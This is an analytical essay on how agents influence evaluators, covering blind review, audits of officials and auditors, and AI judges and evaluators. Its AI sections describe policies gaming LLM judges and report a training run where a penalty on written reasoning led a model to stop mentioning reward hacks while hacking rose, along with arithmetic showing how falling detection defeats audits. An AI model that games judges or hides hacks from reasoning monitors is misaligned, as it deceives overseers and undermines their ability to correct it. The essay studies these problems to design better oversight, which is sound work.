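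A small number of known answers may do more than extra judges. Rentschler and Roberts showed the judge the correct answer on 1% of the training problems, and this largely prevented the collapse. The reward's logarithmic form may help to explain why so few were enough. If a trick raises the judge's probability of saying "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99, the reward rises by only about 0.1. If the judge knows the answer and that probability drops to 0.0001, the reward falls by about 9. One such loss in a hundred problems nearly cancels the gains on the rest. A reward that counted acceptances would punish the trick much less, so 1% might not be enough elsewhere. Known answers also help only with tricks that the judge will reject once it knows the answer, and much open-ended work has no such answer.

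### Separating the number of judges from what they share

Adding a judge to a real panel changes several things at once, including the panel's average accuracy and the weaknesses its members share. Afrin and Shihab varied the number of judges, their correlation and the amount of search separately, across 120 combinations, but they did this in simulations with bell-shaped errors and did not train a policy.

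A decisive experiment would do the same with a real policy. Researchers could make copies of one judge and plant a few weaknesses in each, such as giving higher scores to answers that contain a certain phrase. Depending on the panel, the judges would share all, some or none of their weaknesses. Panels would have one, two, four or eight judges, all equally accurate on ordinary answers. The same policy would train against each panel on problems whose answers neither the policy nor the judges could see, for long enough to reach the kind of collapse that Rentschler and Roberts saw.

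Some runs should average the judges' scores, some should use the score of one judge drawn at random, and some should require unanimity. If the 1/n argument is right, averaging and random draws will lead to about the same split of effort, though the noisier reward from random draws may slow learning. Tricks aimed at one judge will also fade as the panel grows, but tricks that work on all the judges won't.

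Researchers should also show the policy's answers to judges outside the panel. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends testing whether exploits transfer between judges, instead of relying on how often a panel agrees. If a policy trained against eight judges with different planted weaknesses still fools all of them, the judges must share a weakness that nobody planted. Researchers could then repeat the runs with judges that differ more deeply, perhaps including people, whose errors only partly overlap with those of AI models.

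The Chinese experiment needs a similar extension. It had only two supervisors for each graduate and didn't vary how much the supervisors' tastes overlapped. A larger organisation could give some employees three or four possible evaluators, and compare employees whose evaluators want the same things with employees whose evaluators want different things. If hiding the evaluator's identity helps much less when the evaluators' tastes are alike, the gain came from reducing efforts to influence a particular evaluator.

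## Whether blind review removes influence

The Chinese graduates worked harder when they didn't know who would evaluate them. Blind review hides the agent from the evaluator instead. An orchestra puts a screen in front of the candidate, and a journal takes the authors' names off the manuscript. A reviewer who doesn't know whose work it is can't repay a favour, defer to a famous name or look after a former student. But the reviewer still sees the work, so confident prose, handsome charts and an inflated abstract are just as persuasive.

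In the earlier example, an agent with two open channels of influence, weighted 0.5 and 0.4, put 71% of its effort into the work. If the first channel is identity and the second is presentation, perfect blinding closes the first and raises that share to 86%. However, a reviewer who can't see a name may rely more on how well the paper reads. If that pushes the weight of presentation above 0.64 and nothing else changes, the agent does less work than it did before blinding.

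People often earn a good reputation through careful work, so a reviewer who favours known authors is partly responding to influence and partly rewarding past effort. Blinding removes that delayed reward, along with any accurate information the author's name gives about the paper.

### One paper under three names

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) measured how an author's name affected reviews of a single manuscript at a finance journal. The manuscript was by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known researcher at the same university. The journal's editor invited 3,299 people to review it. Some saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's and some neither. The main comparison covers 313 reviewers whose invitations named neither author, so the name couldn't affect who agreed to review.

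| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave the paper higher marks on all six of the journal's routine questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions. They couldn't win his gratitude, because the authors never learned who had reviewed the paper. Huber and colleagues think the reviewers assumed that a paper by Smith must be good.

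The study used only one paper, and few authors have a Nobel prize. The penalty for being unknown may also be smaller in ordinary reviewing. Reviewers who accepted an invitation that already named Inoua were milder, and their verdicts weren't significantly harsher than those from fully anonymous review. Smith's advantage remained large either way.

### Five hundred papers at a conference

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, compared single-blind review, in which reviewers see the authors' names, with double-blind review, in which they don't, across a whole computer science conference. They divided the reviewers at random and assigned each of 500 papers to two single-blind and two double-blind reviewers. They estimated each paper's quality from the double-blind scores and tested whether names influenced the single-blind reviewers beyond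 that quality.

A famous author multiplied the odds of a favourable review by 1.63, a top university by 1.58 and a top company by 2.10. A paper with a 20% chance of a favourable review would therefore have a 34% chance if it came from a top company.

These estimates depend on a poor measure of quality, since the scores of two double-blind reviewers had a correlation of only 0.38. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019) explain in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* that if top companies really do submit better papers, noisy scores capture only part of the difference, and the analysis attributes the rest to the company's name. They find that under plausible conditions, a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate could have a rate of 50% or more, though they don't argue that the bias was absent. Huber and colleagues avoided this problem because all their reviewers read the same paper, so status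 bias does seem to exist, but its usual size remains uncertain.

Average scores at the conference hardly differed between the two groups of reviewers. Seeing authors' names apparently made reviewers more favorable to some authors and less favorable to others, but not more generous overall. This may be why *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, which pooled trials at biomedical journals, found no clear effect of blinding on how often reviewers recommended rejection. Its pooled estimate was also very imprecise, compatible with either a large fall or a moderate rise in rejection recommendations.

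Removing authors' names from a paper doesn't always conceal their identities. Tomkins and colleagues cite work by Hill and Provost, whose software identified anonymous papers' authors 40–50% of the time, and 80% of the time for authors with at least 100 earlier publications. Anonymity is therefore weakest for established authors, who probably benefit most from being recognized.

### Behind the screen

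Musicians are harder to recognise. *Orchestrating Impartiality* (Goldin and Rouse, 2000) describes auditions in which each candidate plays set excerpts for five to ten minutes behind a heavy cloth screen, sometimes after walking in on a carpet that muffles footsteps. Before American orchestras opened up their hiring, music directors largely chose the players themselves, mostly from the students of a select group of teachers. A player could therefore gain by finding the right teacher as well as by practising. The screen removes that advantage, although most orchestras take it down for the final round.

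Goldin and Rouse measured the effect on women, using records from eight orchestras. Bias against women reduces the return to genuine work, because a woman who expects the jury to reject her however well she plays has less reason to practise. It isn't a response to influence, though, since a candidate doesn't choose her sex to impress the jury.

In the raw data, women did slightly worse relative to men in blind auditions than in auditions without a screen. Goldin and Rouse suggest that screens attracted more women, including weaker players. They therefore looked at musicians who had auditioned both ways. In preliminary rounds that led straight to a final, 28.6% of these women advanced with a screen and 19.3% without one, compared with 20.2% and 22.5% of the men. In semi-finals, however, the screen seemed to hurt women's chances of advancing.

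*Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*, a later critique, argues that the samples are too small to support any conclusion. Only one result in the main regressions met the usual standard of significance. Its p-value was 0.042, which rises to about 0.33 after correcting for eight tests. The Japan Times (2019) reported that the statistician Andrew Gelman couldn't work out where the study's 50% improvement came from. Goldin replied that it came from comparing the same people, and 28.6% is indeed about one and a half times 19.3%.

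The critics are right that the evidence is weak, but that doesn't show that screens had no effect. Goldin and Rouse themselves warned of large standard errors and one persistent result in the opposite direction. *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality* (Fang and O'Flaherty, 2020) later found that orchestras hired about four times as many Asian musicians when they used screens, after allowing for differences between years and orchestras. Fang and O'Flaherty had no records of who applied, so they couldn't tell how much of the difference came from fairer judging and how much from more Asian applicants.

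### Biased judgements and redirected effort

These studies measure how evaluators judge and, in the orchestras' case, who auditions. They didn't record whether authors spent more time on research, or musicians practised more, once their names were hidden. A large status bias therefore shows that names influence evaluators, but not how hiding them changes where people put their effort.

Theory suggests that blinding can make people try harder. *Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation* (Taylor and Yildirim, 2011) models an evaluator who knows the agent's ability and sets too strict a standard for agents of low ability. An unknown author who expects rejection has little reason to improve their paper, and a well-known author who expects acceptance may not try to improve theirs either. *First Impression Biases in the Performing Arts* (Droege, 2019) finds that even a sufficiently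 biased evaluator would choose blind auditions, because they give the most able applicants a strong reason to try. Neither model addresses whether authors would spend the extra effort checking their results or rewriting the introduction.

### When style gives the author away

An AI judge can often recognise its own writing even when no name is attached. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, studied judges that prefer their own answers to those of people or other models. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced the preference, but it returned when they removed the differences in style more thoroughly.

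They conclude that judges can recognise their own work at many levels of meaning. A model has habits in its choice of words, but also in the points it raises, their order and the objections it answers. Paraphrasing changes the words but keeps most of the other choices. Perhaps, once two answers read alike, the judge can compare little except their content, and it tends to agree with the content it would have written.

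Style can therefore influence a judge even when nobody attaches a name. A policy can earn more reward by writing as its judge would. AI judges also overrate other models that resemble them, so removing the models' names doesn't make the review blind.

Some apparent self-preference may be ordinary error. A judge that gets a maths problem wrong may accept the same wrong answer from anyone. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected earlier estimates of self-preference for five open models on maths problems, and all five estimates fell by at least 59%. The three Qwen models still showed a significant preference for their own answers, but the two Llama models didn't. Hiding the author better can only reduce the part of self-preference that comes from recognition, because a judge that shares the author's mistakes will make them whether or not it recognises the author.

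### A conference that brought names back

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, used double-blind review in 2026, according to its *General Information*. But submissions for 2027 carry their authors' names and are open to the public. Each author may submit at most five papers, and each paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video of an author explaining it.

According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the reason is that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. The committee worries about a flood of mediocre submissions and about speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own results. It also wants authors to stand behind their work, and they risk more by doing so when everyone can see who wrote it.

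As polished papers become cheap, the text tells a reviewer less about what its author understands. An explanation may tell more if it is much harder to give without understanding. Economists call this a costly signal. Let $V$ be the value of acceptance to an author, $c_1$ the cost of a convincing talk for someone who understands the paper, and $c_2$ the cost for someone who doesn't. The talk separates the two authors if

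$$c_1 < V < c_2$$

Suppose acceptance is worth 50 hours of work. An author who understands the paper can prepare the talk in five hours, but an author who doesn't would have to study for 80, so only the first will make the video. If acceptance were worth 100 hours, the second would study and make the video too. STOC would lose little, since it wants speakers who have learned their subject, and even the quickest way to fake the signal would involve doing much of the work.

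AI could write a script that an author can deliver after ten hours of rehearsal, and the video would then no longer distinguish between authors. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI help with preparing the slides and organising the talk, but an author must appear and present it. Nobody asks questions during a recording, so the video doesn't directly test the ability the committee worries about. Live questioning would be harder to fake, but it would take a lot of time because STOC lists 1,665 submissions. Even watching every video once would take at least 555 hours, and reviewers don't have to watch any.

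The new rules also bring back influences that anonymity had reduced. Reviewers can again be impressed by a famous name, and those who watch the video also see the author's face and hear their accent and manner of speaking. STOC tells reviewers to ignore production quality, but lets them reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. A fluent speaker could therefore beat a nervous one who has a better proof. STOC's *Call for Papers* also puts substantial weight on clear writing, which AI can easily supply.

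Showing reviewers the authors' names makes it easier to keep friends and colleagues from reviewing each other. STOC's rules even exclude a reviewer who owes the author a favour. The size of this benefit is uncertain. In Tomkins and colleagues' experiment, 59 of 121 reviewers who saw names declared a conflict of interest, compared with 47 of 121 who didn't, though the difference could be due to chance.

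STOC might have kept more of the benefits of anonymity by having reviewers score the paper before they saw the names and the video. Public posting makes this difficult because a reviewer can search for the title. For this reason, Huber and colleagues kept their manuscript offline until they had finished collecting reviews.

The committee calls its rules experiments, but they have no comparison group. Submissions roughly doubled from about 800 despite the limit of five, and might have risen further without it. The *Submission Guidelines* for SPAA, a parallel computing conference, keep double-blind review for 2027, but the two conferences differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison.

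### Following the effort

A research funder could test the effect on authors by randomly assigning applicants to different kinds of review before they begin to write. One group would be told that reviewers will see their names, a second that reviewers won't, and a third that anonymous review will be followed by live questions about the proposal. Tomkins and colleagues randomised only the reviewers, which comes too late to change how authors spend their time.

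Applicants could log their hours and submit each draft. Specialists would then check the calculations and rerun some of the pilot studies, while other readers rated the writing. If blinding shifts effort towards the work, the specialists should find fewer errors. If it shifts effort towards polish, the readers' ratings should rise while the number of errors stays the same. The funder should analyse famous and unknown applicants separately, because blinding removes an advantage from the former and a handicap from the latter.

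Researchers could test blind review in AI by training two copies of a policy on problems with hidden answers, using a judge from the same model family. The judge would see the first copy's answers unchanged, but a separate program would rewrite the second copy's answers in a neutral style before the judge saw them. If rewriting removes the policy's influence on the judge, the second copy should solve more problems than the first. If the second copy's scores rise but its accuracy doesn't, it has probably learned to include content that the judge favours and that rewriting can't remove.

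## Whether audits deter influence or push it out of sight

An audit adds a second check instead of hiding something from the evaluator, as blind review does. Someone examines a sample of finished cases more carefully than the evaluator could manage for every case, and an agent caught using influence faces a penalty. Tax offices work this way, and so does a developer who reads a few hundred of a model's transcripts from start to finish. The agent doesn't know in advance which cases the auditor will pick, but it may still find the risk worth taking, or it may switch to a kind of influence that the auditor doesn't look for.

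### How much auditing is enough

Let $g$ be what an agent gains from an act of influence that nobody notices, and $F$ the penalty if an auditor catches it. The auditor examines a share $p$ of all cases and detects influence in those cases with probability $d$, so the agent's chance of getting caught is $pd$. An agent who gets caught loses the gain as well as paying the penalty. Influence is then a losing bet if

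$$p\,d\,F > (1-p\,d)\,g$$

The left side is the average penalty and the right side is the average gain. Rearranging gives

$$p\,d > \frac{g}{g+F}$$

If $g = 10$ and $F = 90$, the right side is 10%. An auditor who detects all of the influence must check more than 10% of cases, one who detects half must check more than 20%, and one who detects a quarter must check more than 40%. If the auditor detects 10% or less, checking every case isn't enough.

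A principal can make up for an auditor's lack of skill by auditing more often, but only up to a point. Suppose the auditor detects 80% of influence today, and each new generation of agents halves that figure by hiding influence better. The audit rate needed to deter the agent starts at 12.5%, then rises to 25% and 50%. After the third halving, the auditor detects only 10%, and no audit rate is enough.

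The principal could raise the penalty instead. With $F = 990$, a perfect auditor needs to check only a little over 1% of cases. An employee can't lose much more than a job and some savings, but a developer can make the penalty in training as large as it likes. The difficulty is that auditors also accuse honest agents. If they do so in a share $e$ of the honest cases they check, honesty has an average cost of $peF$, and the condition becomes

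$$p\,(d-e)\,F > (1-p\,d)\,g$$

If an audit catches influence half the time ($d = 0.5$) and wrongly accuses an honest agent 10% of the time ($e = 0.1$), then with a penalty of 90 the auditor must check about 24% of cases to deter influence. An honest agent then loses 2.2 on average, more than a fifth of what influence would have earned. Raising the penalty to 990 reduces the audit rate to 2.5%, but the honest agent's average loss rises slightly, to about 2.5, and comes from rarer, much larger fines. If the auditor accuses honest agents as often as dishonest ones, no penalty deters influence.

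Rentschler and Roberts in effect ran an audit with a rare, heavy penalty when they showed the judge the answers to 1% of the training problems. With the earlier figures, a gain of about 0.1 and a loss of about 9, the condition requires a detection rate of about 1.1%, so 1% was close to the minimum.

The condition assumes that the agent cares only about averages. People may fear an audit more than the averages justify, or not know how likely one is. A model in training needs no estimate of that likelihood, because it learns from the penalties it receives over thousands of answers.

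### Village roads in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested a large increase in auditing in 608 villages on Java. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel, using a government grant, typically about $8,800. An elected team of villagers bought the materials and hired the workers. Its members could steal by arranging inflated receipts with a supplier, or by billing for labour that villagers had given free.

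A village normally had about a 4% chance of an audit, in which government auditors would check its accounts and inspect the road. At that rate, even if audits caught all cheating, the penalty would have to be more than 24 times the gain to deter it. Olken chose subdistricts at random and told the 283 villages in them that auditors would certainly come, after the programme had awarded the money but before the villages started building.

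Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. A separate team of engineers dug samples out of the finished roads and asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about their earnings. Olken also built test roads to see how much material is lost when nobody steals. He defined missing spending as the difference between what a village claimed to have spent and what the engineers estimated the road had cost.

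Missing spending averaged 24% across all the villages. The certainty of an audit reduced it by about eight percentage points, which implies a fall from roughly 28% to 20%, or about $700 on a typical grant.

A fifth of the money still went missing when every village expected an audit, probably because the experiment raised $p$ from 4% to 100% but left $d$ and $F$ low. Olken points out that the auditors mostly found procedural faults and seldom found evidence that could prove a crime. Prosecutions were rare in any case, so the likelier penalty was embarrassment when the auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting.

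In villages that expected an audit, officials also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, which Olken treats as suggestive evidence that one form of corruption can replace another. This probably did less harm than the theft, because a relative who is paid for a day's work still helps to build the road, though a poorer neighbour may have needed the job more. The engineers would count that wage as a real cost, so the eight-point fall doesn't reflect any harm from favouritism.

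Olken also worried that closer monitoring might only move money from village officials to the auditors, much as Tirole's engineer can share in the worker's savings. The engineers' samples help to rule this out, because a bribed auditor could have approved a thin road but couldn't have added gravel to it.

Olken also tried to get ordinary villagers to monitor the projects. Invitations raised attendance by about 40% at the meetings where officials accounted for the money, but total missing spending hardly changed. Missing wages fell substantially, but missing materials did not, and materials made up most of the spending. Olken's explanation is that villagers had a personal interest in checking wages but left it to others to check materials such as gravel. Anonymous comment forms reduced missing spending in some cases, but only when schools handed them out. When the village government handed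 them out, local elites could direct the forms to their supporters.

### A checklist that discouraged auctions

An audit can also change the behaviour of officials who have nothing to hide. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2017) studies how public bodies in Chile buy goods and services. A body can hold an auction, in which suppliers compete, or give a contract directly to a supplier it has chosen. Auctions are more open but involve more steps and rules, so auditors had more to check and found more infractions.

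Chile's audit office gave public bodies a risk score and was more likely to audit those above a threshold. Gerardino and colleagues compared bodies just above the threshold with bodies just below it, since the two groups should otherwise have been similar. The audits led to fewer auctions and more direct contracts.

Suppose a careful official breaks 2% of the rules by accident. If an auction has 50 rules and a direct contract has 20 (both invented numbers), the auditor will find an average of one infraction per auction and 0.4 per direct contract. The official gets a cleaner record by avoiding auctions. The false accusation rate $e$ from the earlier condition is in effect higher for auctions, so the audit discourages officials from using them.

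The audit encouraged officials to avoid auctions, which make favouritism harder, and this is a worse shift than the one in Indonesia. Fewer auctions aren't always a loss, since a direct contract may suit a small or urgent purchase. Auditors could reduce the incentive to avoid auctions by counting infractions per rule checked, or by putting the same effort into direct contracts, for instance by finding out what other suppliers would have charged.

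### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

The auditors in Indonesia and Chile worked for the government, but in the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. An auditor who reported the truth could expect to lose the client, so more frequent audits of this kind would only have produced more false reports.

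In a two-year experiment with 473 plants, Duflo and colleagues changed the auditors' incentives at about half the plants. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers later repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations. The second result matters more here because it shows that at least some plants found it worthwhile to pollute less when they could no longer rely on a favorable report.

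Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Theory suggests that the repeat measurements were important. A plant can still bribe an auditor whom someone else assigned and paid, and without a second measurement nobody would find out.

The repeat measurements were an audit of the auditors, and the same condition applies to them. If a false report earns an auditor 10 and exposure costs 90 in lost work, an accurate second team needs to check just over 10% of the reports to deter false ones. A principal who can't afford a trustworthy audit of every plant may be able to afford these checks.

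### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

An AI model can become harder to audit even if no one bribes the auditor. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this reasoning to look for reward hacking, because it often mentions the shortcuts a model takes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the written reasoning.

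Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. The run was small and not part of any production model. The first two rows of the table are scaled so that the level at the start of training is 100.

| Measure | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the reasoning | 100 | 39 |
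| Signs of hacking in the solutions | 100 | 126 |
| Share of hacks the model didn't mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

Monitoring the model's reasoning would have shown a 61% improvement over the run, but the solutions showed more signs of hacking than before. If those signs fairly reflect the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. On that assumption, unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from about 89 to 80.

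In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them in the run where it did apply. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra hacking, because hacking often increases during training anyway.

If an auditor caught every hack that the model mentioned and missed all the others, the detection rate would have fallen from about 89% to 64%. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 90, the audit rate needed to deter hacking rises from 11% to 16%, which is still practical. But if training continued until the model mentioned fewer than one hack in ten, even auditing every answer wouldn't be enough.

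Hiding the hack was easy here because it earns the same reward whether or not the model mentions it. The village officials had no equally good alternative, since a job for a cousin is a poor substitute for cash. Google gives the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. Developers can still read the reasoning to find loopholes, then close them by changing the task or its scoring.

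### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI developers also face audits of their safety work, in which the developer is the agent and outside evaluators report on it to the public. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto its reports. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would send staff to work inside the company.

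Both arrangements avoid the worst feature of the old system in Gujarat, in which auditors depended on fees from the firms they audited. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will take no payment for its six-week assessment, although OpenAI will cover the computing costs.

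The companies still choose their evaluators. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Before METR's team moved in, Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. Evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to be tactful, but they also have a reason to be frank if they want the public's trust. None of this is evidence that any evaluator has softened a finding.

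The companies also have some control over what the public learns. In Indonesia, the main penalty was a public reading of the auditors' findings. These evaluators also depend on publicity because they can't impose fines. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report, so it would learn of a problem found only in such a model, but the public wouldn't learn of it from this assessment.

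Redactions can weaken the penalty too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

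The agreements do offer some protection. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and Transluce will publish a record of the access that OpenAI refused. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo Research, another of its evaluators, to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

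Transluce's published terms don't include repeat measurements like Gujarat's, and outsiders can't repeat an assessment without seeing the evidence. A second team could repeat it if bound by the same duty of confidentiality. A regulator or a shared fund could choose which assessments to repeat, pay for the repeats, and assign evaluators to companies at random. But few organisations have the necessary skills, so random assignment might mean choosing among three or four.

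### When relocation cancels the gain

Suppose the audited kind of influence costs the principal $L_1$ each time, and the kind that replaces it costs $L_2$. If a share $s$ of the agents whom the audit deters switch to the replacement, the principal's average gain for each deterred act, before paying for the audit, is

$$L_1 - sL_2$$

Shifting influence out of sight cancels the gain from audits when $sL_2$ is as large as $L_1$. Agents choose between kinds of influence based on their own benefit, so the result depends on how closely that benefit matches the principal's loss.

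When an official steals, the principal loses about as much as the official gains. If another method would have brought in more money with no more risk or effort, the official would probably have used it before the audit. The method the official switches to should therefore cost the principal no more than the original one, and switching can reduce the benefit of the audit but not reverse it. The experiment in Indonesia fits this, since missing spending fell even though officials gave more jobs to relatives.

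This limit doesn't apply when the agent's gain is very different from the principal's loss. A Chilean official who avoids an auction gains only a cleaner record, but the public may pay a much higher price for whatever the official buys. In Google's run, an unmentioned hack earned the model no more than an open one, but it was worse for the developer, who could no longer find it by reading the reasoning. Suppose every hack does 10 units of damage, and developers can repair half the damage from hacks they know about. The loss is then $L_1 = 5$ for an open hack and $L_2 = 10$ for an unmentioned one, so a penalty on open hacks does no good if half of the hacks it deters reappear as unmentioned ones, and does harm if more do.

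A principal can make it harder for influence to move out of sight by auditing the result instead of the traces that influence leaves. Officials can falsify receipts and a model can leave a shortcut out of its reasoning, but the surest way to pass an engineer's test of a road is to put enough gravel in it. For AI, the nearest equivalent is to run a sample of the model's programs on tests it has never seen, or to repeat some of its experiments. That costs much more than reading a transcript, but under the condition for deterrence, a small sample can be enough if the auditor rarely misses anything. Auditing results is hardest for work such as a research proposal or an argument that a model is safe, where the result may not be known for years. Auditors then have to rely on what the agent wrote, and their detection rate will probably fall as agents get better at writing it.
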